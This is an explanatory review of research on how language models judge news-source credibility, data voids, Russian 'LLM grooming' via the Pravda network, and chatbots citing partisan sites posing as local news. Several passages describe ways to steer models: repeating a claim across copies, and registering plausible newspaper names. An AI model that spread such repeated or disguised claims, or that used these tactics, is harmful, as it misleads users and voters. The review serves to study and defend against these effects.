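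Hernandes and Corsi did find a faint link between a site's popularity and GPT-4's accuracy when they asked the model for the political leaning of 5,877 news sites. GPT-4 was given only each site's domain and could decline to answer. It declined for about two-thirds of the sites, more often for unpopular ones. Its agreement with Media Bias/Fact Check was lowest in the least popular quarter of sites (0.64), peaked at 0.91 in the second most popular quarter, and fell to 0.77 in the most popular, perhaps because people write so many contradictory things about famous outlets. In a regression, popularity and country together explained under 2% of the variation in the size of GPT-4's errors. Judging political leaning is also different from judging credibility, and possibly easier, since outlets often reveal their politics in their headlines.

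### Famous outlets are easier

Yang and Menczer's models date from 2024 or earlier. Later audits used newer models on much smaller sets of outlets.

Prama and Islam (2025), in *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, gave nine models nearly the same prompt about the country's 20 most popular outlets. Correlations averaged 0.72 among the models and 0.45 between models and experts, close to the original figures. The experts were 32 people in journalism and media studies, many of them young, and with only 20 outlets, 0.45 is about the smallest correlation that would be statistically significant. The paper is also inconsistent about whether larger models declined to answer more or less often. Still, this modest replication suggests that the weak agreement isn't limited to the American press.

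Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) got far better results in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*. They asked three open models about 27 American and 20 German outlets, all prominent enough to appear in national opinion surveys.

| Audit | Outlets | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and Menczer | 3,077 sites that all nine models rated | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Prama and Islam | 20 in Bangladesh | 0.45 on average |
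| Wenzel Neves and colleagues | 27 in the United States | 0.80 to 0.84 |
| Wenzel Neves and colleagues | 20 in Germany | 0.86 to 0.93 |

The choice of outlets may account for most of the difference, rather than any improvement in the models. Wenzel Neves and colleagues raise another possibility, that the experts' ratings were already in the models' training data. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B named one of the rating sources in 1.8% of its explanations, and Llama 3.3 70B did so occasionally.

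Repeating a published rating is a good way to judge a famous newspaper, but it can't work for a site that nobody has rated. The other large audits also score models against expert ratings, so they can only include sites that experts have already rated. Their results probably overstate how well models judge other sites.

### Reading the page

A page gives a model far more to judge by than a domain name alone. To test how much this helps, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, gave six models only the text of 2,302 English-language news homepages and asked them to label each outlet "reliable" or "unreliable". They kept the 2,286 outlets that every model labelled in the right format, of which NewsGuard rated 1,188 reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

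The prompt had no "don't know" option, so this is the closest thing to a test of forced judgment. The models identified 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets. They did worse on the reliable ones, of which GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected 32% and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. Those two models also rejected about three-quarters of the outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check puts in its middle category. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, the published version of the study, suggests that a homepage may not show some of what NewsGuard looks for, such as a corrections policy.

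If a system rejects every outlet it rates as doubtful, it spreads few weak sources, though it also hides many good ones. This complicates the argument that requiring an answer spreads unreliable information. But forcing a model to pick a label is different from forcing it to answer a question. A chatbot that has found only one page about a clinic may use that page even if it would have labelled the publisher unreliable.

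Loru and colleagues also repeated the test with domain names in place of pages. They scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the sites in a category a model finds with how often it is right when it assigns that category. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78 from the name and 0.86 from the page, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79. The page added little, so the models may have been recognising many of the outlets rather than assessing them. Most of the outlets had a national or international audience, so the models could already have known them.

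Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, removed that shortcut. Their system never sees the outlet's name. Llama 3.3 70B reads each article, checks it against Google search results, and looks for propaganda, political bias and misleading headlines. The system then weights each article by its age,

weight = 1 / (year of the newest article − year of this article + 1)

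and a simple decision tree turns the weighted totals into a low, medium or high rating.

The test covered 60 outlets whose articles Llama probably hadn't seen in training. Half of the outlets had launched after Llama's release, and Llama couldn't identify any of the 60 from the text. The system agreed with Media Bias/Fact Check on 92% of them. GPT-5.5, judging from its stored knowledge, agreed on 56%, compared with 33% for random choice. A model that got 80% of the 30 established outlets right and guessed at the 30 new ones would score about the same as GPT-5.5, but there is no evidence that GPT-5.5 did this.

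Letting a model read an outlet's articles isn't enough for it to judge credibility reliably. On the full set of 300 outlets, GPT-5.5 read up to five articles from each and matched the experts only 59% of the time, while the system matched them 88% of the time. Checking claims probably helped the system, since the share of factual articles was the most important input to its final rating. But its decision tree had also learned the boundaries between low, medium and high from Media Bias/Fact Check's own labels, whereas GPT-5.5 had to guess them.

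A small site gives the system little evidence, which can lead to mistakes. The system had only five articles from the outlet act.tv, one from 2025 and four from 2016. The newest had a weight of 1 and the others 0.1 each, so one article made up 71% of the total weight (1/1.4). Llama misjudged that article as factual, and the outlet's rating rose from medium to high. The system also rated Fox News highly credible from one harmless article, while Media Bias/Fact Check rates it low. None of the errors that Eldifrawi and colleagues examined involved an outlet with eight or more articles.

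Ordinary readers may judge sources no better than models do. Loru and colleagues had 50 Italians judge news sites by browsing each homepage and up to two articles, while agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps on the same 31 sites. The agents identified all the unreliable outlets but rejected about 80% of those that the people considered reliable. However, the people's verdicts barely matched NewsGuard's ratings, so their disagreement with the agents is weak evidence that the agents were wrong. A model that is often wrong could still be an improvement on a reader clicking through search results.

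### A claim that appears twice

Systems that search usually retrieve several pages, which may disagree. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) argues that false citations are becoming rarer as models improve, but that larger models don't make the retrieved sources any more trustworthy. Yang and Menczer note that leaked instructions for popular chatbots, which the companies haven't confirmed, tell them to consider credibility when choosing sources. Nobody outside the companies knows how the models apply these instructions.

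Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied the choice with invented sources, so that no model could have stored anything about them. They gave 13 open models two tables that differed on one fact about a fictional person, place or organisation, such as a date of birth. The model had to choose between answers A and B. They measured how far the sources' names changed its choice:

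source preference = probability of A with sources named − probability of A without them

If a model gives A a 50% probability when neither table has a source, and 70% when A comes from a government registry and B from a social media user, its preference for the registry is 20 percentage points. The researchers ran every pair in both orders, because models also tend to favour an option based on whether it comes first or second.

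All 13 models preferred a claim with a named source to one without. Overall, they ranked governments first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. When a well-known source and an obscure one disagree and the model can see which is which, it tends to favour the well-known one, which counts against the idea that models naturally promote little-known sources.

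Schuster and colleagues set a claim from a government source against a conflicting claim from social media, which they presented in three ways. Repeating the social media claim overturned the ranking of the sources.

| Presentation of the social media claim | Average shift towards it |
|---|---|
| Two separate tables, from two different users | 33.9 points |
| Two copies of one user's table | 30.0 points |
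| One table, naming two users who agree | 6.2 points |

The models responded more to repeated text than to additional sources, although only an additional source is a reason to believe a claim more. Two copies of a table from one user changed the answer almost as much as two tables from different users, while a single table attributed to two users hardly changed it. A repeated claim with no named source could also influence the models more than a single claim with a named source. A website with little credibility could therefore benefit more from getting other sites to copy its text than from improving its reputation.

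Allowing the models to abstain didn't solve the problem. "Can't be answered" was the right response because nothing in the tables could settle the disagreement, but eight of the 13 models gave it less than a 10% probability when the tables named their sources.

An instruction to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to give the same answers when a table appeared twice as the original gave when it appeared once. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repeating an unsourced claim that conflicted with a government source by 79%, from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept 72.5% of its earlier preference for the government source. The training examples used only newspapers and private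 individuals as sources, so the improvement extended to kinds of source the training hadn't covered.

This fix is partial, and the evidence for it comes from one small model choosing between tidy tables without reasoning first. Real pages paraphrase one another, and a system can't delete every repeated claim, because some repetition is genuine confirmation. The training also makes a model's preferences steadier without making them correct.

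The same experiments raise a doubt about all the audits that ask for ratings, because a model may rate a site poorly when asked about it and still repeat its claims. Schuster and colleagues asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, then compared the replies with the models' choices between conflicting claims. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the replies favored one source and the choices favored the other.

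### A new local paper and a fake one

A site's trustworthiness is separate from how much evidence a rater has about it. A single scale confuses the two, since a score of 0.5 could mean a mixed record or no record. Yang and Menczer avoid this by using −1 for unknown sites. A choice between "reliable" and "unreliable" doesn't make the distinction, and neither do Eldifrawi and colleagues' three levels, since an outlet judged on one article gets the same kind of rating as an outlet judged on hundreds.

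Suppose two news sites for the same small town open in the same month. Two reporters run the Ashcombe Courier and attend council meetings. Someone with no connection to the town runs the Ashcombe Herald using a text generator. The Herald copies weather forecasts and football results, and occasionally adds a false story about a local clinic.

A model given only the names has no basis for telling the two sources apart, so −1 is the right answer for both. If it has to choose, the word "Herald" makes it more likely to pick the fake. Schuster and colleagues built their fictional newspapers from common American titles and invented place names, and most of the models preferred them to private individuals. Most also slightly preferred a newspaper from the same place as the subject of the question. Trusting newspaper-like names is sensible while nearly everything called the Herald is a real newspaper,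 but anyone can exploit that rule by registering a suitable domain.

The homepages may not be enough to tell the two sites apart either. When Loru and colleagues asked models which words had decided each verdict, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick often gave "local news" as a mark of reliability. Both sites would have plenty of it. A staff page and a statement of ownership should count for more, but the Herald can invent those. Professional fact-checkers leave the site to see what others say about it, but this helps little in a site's first month.

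Checking individual articles should work better, though at first it could favour the fake site. The weather and football results are easy to confirm elsewhere, but the Courier's report on a council vote may be the only account of the meeting. Eldifrawi and colleagues' system classes an article as "mixed" if some of its claims are accurate and others can't be verified. An honest paper that does original reporting could therefore score lower than a site that copies, at least until someone checks the clinic story.

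So the premise holds for this pair, but a model amplifies the Herald only if it rates both sites well or uses the Herald's story regardless of the rating. If it declines to judge either site or rates both low, the Herald gains nothing, although the Courier loses readers it deserves. The aldf.com answers show that a familiar-looking name can produce a high rating, while in the homepage tests some models leaned towards rejection.

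Even a model that judges sites fairly well will accept many weak ones if its search finds enough of them. For example, a model might reject 90% of weak sites and mistakenly reject 30% of sound ones. If a search finds 50 of each, the model accepts 5 weak sites and 35 sound ones, so one in eight accepted sites is weak. If the search finds 90 weak sites and 10 sound ones, the same rejection rates leave 9 weak sites and 7 sound ones, so most of the accepted sites are weak.

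## Data voids, where few reliable pages exist

The argument's last premise is that when few publishers cover a question, unreliable sources make up a larger share of what a search can find. The evidence supports this for questions that someone has a reason to write about and reliable outlets have not covered. It gives much less support for obscure subjects in general, because for most of them no one has anything to gain by publishing.

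### A town of 500 people

Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" in 2018. In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) applied it to search terms for which the relevant material is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". One of their examples is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Google and Bing reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page consisted mostly of pages that services such as AccuWeather and Yellow Pages generate automatically for every town in the country. The rest were a few Wikipedia entries, news stories and court records. Bing recorded so few searches for the name in February 2018 that Golebiewski and boyd thought the searches were probably their own.

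They warn that a newcomer could easily get a page about the town onto that first screen, and people go on to the second screen in fewer than 3% of Bing searches. But they don't report that anyone had tried. The results were dull and had little information, which is probably normal for an obscure subject.

Their definition makes the premise that voids contain weak sources look stronger than it is. If "deeply problematic" results are enough to make a search term a void, the premise is partly true by definition. Testing it requires defining a data void only by having few or no reliable pages, and examining separately what fills the void.

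In the longer edition of the report, Golebiewski and boyd (2019) describe five types:

- **Breaking news.** After a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, people suddenly searched for a town that hardly anyone had written about. Activists spread a false claim that the killer belonged to the left-wing movement Antifa, and it reached the first page of results within hours.
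- **Strategic new terms.** Someone invents a phrase, publishes pages that use it, and then gets other people to search for it.
- **Outdated terms.** Writers abandon an old name for something while the public goes on searching for it.
- **Fragmented concepts.** Rival political camps use different words for one subject, so each finds only its own pages.
- **Problematic queries.** Some phrases are common only among extremists. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015, wrote that searching for one such phrase about race and crime had led him to a white supremacist site.

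Only some data voids involve obscure subjects. Race and crime is a heavily studied topic, and the void existed only for people who searched for a particular phrase. After the murders, journalists wrote about the phrase and the search results became more varied, while white nationalists moved on to a new phrase.

Long before chatbots, search engines also had to give an answer. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls that designers built them to return "something, anything", and that users were never told there wasn't enough information.

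### A void in the web and a gap in a model

A data void is a shortage of reliable pages on a subject. It often coincides with a shortage of facts stored in a language model, because models learn from text and much of that text comes from the web, but either can occur without the other.

| | Good pages exist | Few or no good pages exist |
|---|---|---|
| **The model has stored the answer** | Who carried out the massacre in Bucha, Ukraine? | How many rocks should I eat? |
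| **The model has not stored the answer** | What do this week's polls show in a Senate race? | Which technology reporter can eat the most hot dogs? |

Models do well when reliable information is plentiful. McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard reports in *AI and Data Voids* (2025) that every leading chatbot the company tested except DeepSeek correctly attributed the Bucha killings to Russian forces and rejected the Kremlin's denials. DeepSeek gave the Chinese government's position.

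The Senate race is a gap in the model's knowledge but not a data void. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) point out in *Inside AI's election news diet* that a model's training ends well before polling day, so anything current about a race has to come from pages it finds. Good pages usually exist for a prominent race, so retrieval is the right remedy.

Reliable pages can be scarce even when a model has the knowledge to answer a question. Any large model has stored plenty about what people can safely eat, but hardly anyone has written a serious page about how many rocks to eat. In May 2024, soon after Google began showing American users model-written summaries called AI Overviews, one of them recommended eating at least one small rock a day. The advice came from an article in The Onion, a satirical newspaper, that a geological software company had republished. Liz Reid, then head of Google Search,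 explained in a company blog post that practically nobody had asked the question before and that little serious material addressed it. She called this a "data void" or "information gap". According to boyd, Google had adopted "information gap" to avoid using "data void", a term that a Microsoft employee had invented.

In this case, the model would have given a better answer from its own knowledge than it did with retrieval. But a shortage of good pages can't explain all of that month's errors. Another AI Overview suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to make the cheese stick, apparently because of an old joke on Reddit. The web has plenty of sound advice about pizza, so that error came from choosing a bad source over good ones.

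Models had neither stored facts nor good pages to draw on for the hot-dog question. Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, made up both the subject and the claim when he invented a ranking of technology reporters in 2026. No other page ranked those reporters, so a search could find nothing to contradict his, and no amount of training could have given a model the true order. His test shows that a single page can be enough to produce a false answer when no other page covers the subject. It doesn't show how often this happens with real questions, because nobody had a reason to ask this one until he wrote about it.

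Sadeghi describes a more serious example from January 2025. After a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih, Russian state media claimed that it had killed Jepp Hansen, a Danish F-16 pilot who was training Ukrainian forces. Denmark's military said it had no such instructor. Before the claim, the name was associated online only with an obscure nineteenth-century immigrant to America. Several chatbots repeated the story as fact, and someone who had heard the rumour could easily have asked one about it.

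### When searching makes a false story more believable

People who use an ordinary search engine run into data voids too. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments to test whether searching helps Americans recognise false news. They chose popular articles from mainstream and low-quality sites and had six professional fact-checkers judge them. In four of the experiments, participants saw each article within about three days of publication.

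In the first experiment, the researchers encouraged a random half of the participants to search online before judging an article. That raised the share who rated a false article as true by 5.7 percentage points, from about 30%. In the second, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had called it true changed their answer to false.

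Data voids can last for months, and they can exist for a single false story even when its subject is widely covered. In the third experiment, which used the same articles three to six months later, searching still raised belief in the false ones by 6.6 points. In the fourth, which used false articles about Covid-19 in June 2020, when few subjects had more coverage, searching raised it by 6.7 points. Aslett and colleagues note that fact-checkers never examine most false stories.

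In the fifth experiment, participants installed a browser extension that saved the top ten Google results for each search, and the researchers classified the sites using NewsGuard's reliability ratings. Searching raised belief in false articles by 10.7 points. Among people who searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable site, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true one. People's belief in false articles rose when at least a tenth of the links they saw were unreliable. Those who saw only very reliable sites were no more likely to believe a false article than people who hadn't searched.

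This is good evidence that weak sources make up a larger share of results on such questions, but 62% of the people who searched about a false article saw no unreliable site. The comparison also doesn't prove that poor results caused the extra belief, because people chose their own search terms, and those who got poor results may have been more credulous to begin with. Searching can also help, since it raised belief in true articles too, by 15 points in the fifth experiment.

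The wording of the search mattered more than the subject. When people pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Some of that difference arose because searching for a headline tends to return the article itself, but even with the original article excluded, the figures were 57% and 18%. One false story claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches that used that phrase, 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of those that used "famine" without "engineered" in front of it did.

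Someone can therefore get out of a data void by dropping one word from the search. A chatbot with web access usually writes its own search terms, so it may search for "famine" and find good pages that the user would have missed. If it copies the user's phrase, it searches the same void.

*How to detect information voids using longitudinal data* (2026) tests the premise more broadly by comparing how much people want to know about a subject with how much others publish about it. It measures publication through Facebook, Twitter and news articles, and demand partly through Wikipedia. In data on Covid-19 vaccines, the periods it classifies as voids had more misinformation and less credible content. This comes close to confirming the premise directly, but for a famous subject that was short of answers. A village brass band has little coverage and almost no demand, so there is little incentive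 to publish rubbish about it.

### Flooding the web, or finding it empty

The best-known dispute about data voids and chatbots concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 sites that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims as fact a third of the time, often citing Pravda articles. Because few people read the tens of thousands of articles the network publishes each week, NewsGuard concluded that they are meant to reach search engines and language models. This practice has become known as *LLM grooming*.

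In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) compared the flooding explanation with a simpler one, that chatbots cite Pravda when no better source has covered the question. They reasoned that if flooding had worked, links to Pravda should appear in answers to all kinds of questions, whereas data voids should produce them only in answers to neglected ones.

On 22 April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which produced 416 replies.

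| Questions | Replies | Replies citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| 3 about claims that major outlets had widely debunked | 96 | 0 |
| 5 from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| 5 modelled on stories found only on Pravda sites | 160 | 20 (13%) |

Thirty-four replies (8%) cited a Pravda site and 21 (5%) supported a false claim, but only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Of the other 30 replies with Pravda links, ten described the reports as conflicting, and just one identified Pravda as an outlet known for disinformation. The rest expressed doubt about the claim or connected it with disinformation.

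As with "engineered famine", changing one word in a question about biological weapons changed whether Copilot cited Pravda. When the researchers asked whether American laboratories were developing such weapons in Ukraine, a claim that journalists have often debunked, no reply cited Pravda. When they asked the same about Armenia, Copilot cited Pravda all eight times.

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that missing coverage explains most of the references. They describe the study as preliminary, and its effective sample is much smaller than the 416 replies they collected. Every chatbot except Gemini gave nearly the same answer each time, so its eight replies to a question provide little more evidence than one. The comparison therefore rests mainly on 13 questions, five of which drew any Pravda links. Even if coverage had no effect on which questions drew links, there would be about a one in five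 chance that none of the three widely debunked claims would draw any. Copilot also produced 28 of the 34 links, while ChatGPT and Gemini produced none, so the choice of chatbot mattered at least as much as the question.

Missing coverage doesn't explain the false answers well either. Two-thirds of them came from Gemini, which never cited Pravda and was by far the least consistent when asked the same question again, as you would expect if it were guessing. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that models were making things up, partly because several chatbots supported the same false claims and none invented web addresses. But each prompt required a "yes" or "no", so two chatbots that were guessing would often agree, and the format gave them no easy way to abstain.

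Sadeghi's article makes the fullest case for deliberate flooding. It appeared in Lawfare four months before Alyukov and colleagues' paper but addresses their main points. Part of its evidence is a statement of intent by John Mark Dougan, an American who works as a Kremlin propagandist. He told a round table in Moscow in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Sadeghi (2024) had already found chatbots repeating stories from Dougan's network of fake local newspapers in a third of their answers.

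Dougan's statement is good evidence of intent, but it doesn't reliably show that the effort succeeded. Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin operations often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets.

Sadeghi also argues that when a false story is repeated on dozens of sites, blocking some of them won't remove it from chatbots' answers. By May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated the same stories, citing other unreliable Russian sources instead. This fits Schuster and colleagues' finding that models favour a claim that appears twice, even when both copies come from the same user.

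NewsGuard also explains why other researchers find lower rates. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* states that the company's audits test false claims in the month they are spreading, and that chatbots improve as reliable reporting appears. Alyukov and colleagues reused NewsGuard's questions about a month after its report, and by then the report itself was a page debunking those claims. The explanation is fair, but it also supports much of the other side's case, because it means the errors depend on how much good coverage exists.

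Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard didn't publish all its prompts, used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and counted some replies as failures even though they had flagged the claim as false. NewsGuard says its leading questions and its prompts imitating malicious users test chatbots where the stakes are highest. The two groups therefore measured somewhat different things. A failure rate of one third may be a reasonable estimate for determined or badly misled users, but neither group's figure estimates what ordinary users encounter. NPR's later test, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), found that chatbots failed less often than search results.

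The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest about how the stories reach chatbots. Sadeghi uses the idea of data voids throughout, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target them. They doubt that Pravda does, because it translates pro-Kremlin material wholesale, whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But this is weak evidence against intent, since a network that publishes about everything will fill many voids without aiming at any. Intent hardly matters to the argument about obscure subjects, because the network's pages were among the few available on those questions either way.

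### Newspapers with one subject

A data void is dangerous when few reporters cover a subject and someone has a reason to fill the gap, and local politics meets both conditions. Metric Media, a network of more than 1,200 American sites that look like local newspapers, says its purpose is to fill a "growing void in local and community news". The Tow Center, which has studied the network since 2019, calls the sites partisan outlets posing as local news organisations.

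In September 2026, NewsGuard published an audit of how seven chatbots answered questions about that year's elections. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 81 of the 168 answers (48.2%) cited at least one partisan site styled as local news. Only one answer labeled a site it cited as partisan.

The counts are striking, even allowing for NewsGuard's commercial interest. They show how often chatbots use such sites and how rarely the chatbots identify them, but not whether the information was false, since a partisan site can report a candidate's voting record correctly. An overall average also can't establish that chatbots used these sites because other coverage was scarce. Testing that would require comparing neglected races with heavily reported ones.

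A later NPR test shows a single void more clearly. Huo (2026) reported in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that ChatGPT was citing a network of sites of unknown origin in answers about competitive races for the House of Representatives. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), 19 of the replies, about half, included at least one article from the network. Ten of the sites each promoted one Democrat, and NPR couldn't find out who ran them.

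One question was which candidates in Michigan's 4th district care about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, said he had the "most detailed published affordability plan", and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon had published 16 stories, all about McCann.

A House race in Michigan is not an obscure subject, but a busy newsroom may never publish a comparison as narrow as how much each candidate cares about affordability. The Beacon had an article on it. ChatGPT's answer also favored candidates who had published more material, which is easy to mistake for caring more.

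Names probably helped as well. The Beacon, like the fake Ashcombe Herald in the earlier example, has a plausible newspaper title attached to a real place. NewsGuard had found the same weakness with Russian sites. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that chatbots failed to recognise the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post" as propaganda fronts, and sometimes confused long-established publications with Russian imitations.

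Google's products avoided promoting the sites that ChatGPT cited, according to Huo. Both companies' systems had much the same web pages to draw on in the same weeks. Because independent coverage was scarce, either system could have turned to the Beacon, and whether its articles reached a voter depended on how each system chose its sources.

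## Whether chatbots spread weak sources more than search engines do

According to this argument, systems that must answer spread weak sources further than search engines do. Studies comparing the sites that AI products cite with those that ordinary search engines return have had conflicting results. AI products do better or worse depending on the product, the questions, and how far down the search results a person would have read. Most of these studies use popular questions, so they provide only indirect evidence about obscure ones.

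### Further than what?

*Amplification* is an increase in how many people meet a source or claim, compared with a stated alternative:

amplification = people who meet the claim through the chatbot − people who would meet it under the alternative

Suppose 1,000 people want to know whether an obscure herbal tea cures migraines, and the only page claiming a cure belongs to the company selling the tea. If they ask a chatbot that always answers, it repeats the company's claim to 150 of them. If they use a search engine instead, 250 of them read the company's site, which ranks third in the results.

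| Alternative to the chatbot's answer | People who meet the claim | Amplification by the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot declines and everyone gives up | 0 | +150 |
| The chatbot declines and 400 people search instead | 100 | +50 |
| All 1,000 people use a search engine | 250 | −100 |

The chatbot behaves the same way in all three rows. It spreads the claim more than silence would but less than search would. The middle row probably shows the effect of a refusal most realistically, since some people who get no answer will look elsewhere, and what they find there also affects how far the claim spreads.

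### Citing, repeating and rebutting

A chatbot can also spread a source and its claim separately. It might link to the tea company and endorse the cure, which spreads both. It might repeat the claim without a link, which sends the company no visitors. Or it might link to the company but explain that no trial supports the cure, which gives the company some publicity but warns the reader.

Counting links doesn't show whether a chatbot endorsed a source or rebutted it, and it misses anything a chatbot repeats without a link. Euronews (2025) described chatbots citing Russian disinformation campaigns as sources, and in one case six chatbots stated a fabricated Moldovan story as fact, several linking to the Pravda network. But of the Pravda links that Alyukov and colleagues found, few supported a false claim.

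Even a reliable source may not support the claim it is cited for. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) split Google's AI-written summaries into 98,020 separate claims and checked each against the pages the summary cited. The pages failed to support 11% of the claims. Usually they didn't mention the claim (7.0%), but sometimes they contradicted it (2.7%) or disagreed with one another (1.4%). The 11% is too high because the researchers didn't read cited social media posts. It would fall to about 5% if those posts supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them. The credibility of the sources had little to do with how faithfully the summaries reported them, so a study that examines only the sources can miss false claims that cite a respectable newspaper.

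### Google's summaries and Google's links

Xu and colleagues also ran the most informative comparison of sources. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, they entered 55,393 trending searches into Google from the United States and saved each AI Overview along with the links on the same page. They scored sites from 0 to 1 using the combined expert ratings that Yang and Menczer had used.

The sites in the summaries scored better on average (0.732) than the sites on the whole first page (0.611). Because few people read a whole page of results, the researchers repeated the comparison within each search, using only the links nearest the top.

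| Links included | Average for the summaries' sources | Average for the search links |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

(The summaries' own average shifts slightly between rows because each row includes only searches with scored sites on both sides.)

Google's summaries cite sites that are more credible than the first page of results as a whole, but slightly less credible than the first result. Apart from the whole-page comparison, the differences are small. Much of the summaries' advantage over lower-ranked results comes from linking to social media less often. Half of all first-page links led to platforms such as Facebook, Reddit and YouTube, compared with 14% of the links in summaries.

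On these searches, the 30% of cited sites that did not appear on the first page of results were better on average than the cited sites that did, scoring 0.757 against 0.724.

However, the scores leave out obscure sources that no expert has rated. Only 60% of the summaries' links and 49% of the first-page links led to rated sites. Xu and colleagues report that the rest were mostly social platforms and companies' own sites, but they would also include any little-known news site without a rating. The result also depends somewhat on which rating is used. Two alternative measures also favoured the summaries, while a third showed no significant difference.

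### The opposite result

In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) studied the same Google product and reached the opposite conclusion. They ran about 12,000 searches in 2024 and repeated them in 2025, eventually covering 243 countries and collecting 2.8 million results. The AI summaries linked to significantly more low-credibility sites and significantly fewer high-credibility sites than the ordinary results did.

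Xu and colleagues suggest that the disagreement comes from measurement. Aral and colleagues sorted sites into Media Bias/Fact Check's broad categories, which can put a rigorous newspaper and a partisan outlet in the same class. The broad categories can't be the whole explanation, because the summaries still did better when Xu and colleagues switched to a score based on the same organisation's factual ratings.

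The searches differed as well. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, just over half of which were about sport. Aral and colleagues drew mostly on three collections of ordinary questions from Google, Microsoft and Quora users. Aral and colleagues ran their last searches in November 2025, four months before the other study began, so Google may also have changed how it picks sources in between. Running both sets of searches in the same week would help to separate these explanations, but nobody has done so.

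Aral and colleagues also found that Google's summaries linked to the thousand most visited websites more often than ordinary results did, and to less visited sites less often. If that is right, the summaries gave weak sites more exposure but little-known sites less, which doesn't fit well with the argument about obscure sources. Yang and Menczer warned about sites that are both weak and little known. The study reports credibility and popularity separately, so it can't show whether those sites gained or lost exposure.

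### Six AI products and two search engines

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, December 2025) compared six AI products with ordinary Google and Bing results. The study used 55,936 queries, built from keywords trending in the United States in the summer of 2025, questions Google suggested in response to those keywords, and controversial questions from Quora.

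The AI products gave an average of 4.3 links per answer, while the search engines gave 10.3. Across the study, 37% of the websites appeared only in AI answers and 38% appeared in both kinds of result. When an AI product and a search engine returned the same site, the search engine had most often ranked it first.

A chatbot cites fewer pages than a search engine lists, so whether it exposes people to weak pages more often depends on how many search results they would have looked at. If three of the ten pages a search finds are weak, and a chatbot cites four of the ten at random, the chance that it cites at least one weak page is 1 − (7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7), or about 83%. Someone who skims the whole results page sees all three weak pages, so exposure is less likely with the chatbot. Someone who opens a single result at random has a 30% chance of landing on a weak page, so exposure is nearly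 three times as likely with the chatbot.

Zhang and colleagues measured the cited sites' popularity with the Tranco list, which ranks the world's most visited site first.

| System | Median rank of cited sites | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 713 | 40,442 |
| Google Search | 746 | 41,428 |
| Perplexity | 1,362 | 48,208 |
| Google AI Mode | 1,809 | 43,119 |
| Bing | 2,412 | 48,125 |
| Grok | 2,507 | 42,847 |
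| Gemini | 3,805 | 64,121 |
| Copilot | 3,912 | 69,054 |

The paper concludes that every AI product except ChatGPT tends to cite less popular sites than search engines do. This is true when they are compared with Google, but only Gemini and Copilot cited clearly less popular sites than Bing did. Even Copilot's typical source was among the 4,000 most visited websites in the world, which makes it far more popular than a village news site.

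Overall, the AI products scored no better on credibility than the search engines. Bing scored highest, most of the AI products fell between Bing and Google, and Gemini scored lowest. I would not put much weight on that ranking.

Wikipedia made up about a third of all the rated links and has a slightly negative score (−0.9 on a scale from −10 to 10). Gemini's low score is partly due to citing Wikipedia more than the others did, which few people would call dangerous. Links to bing.com contributed a lot to Bing's high score.

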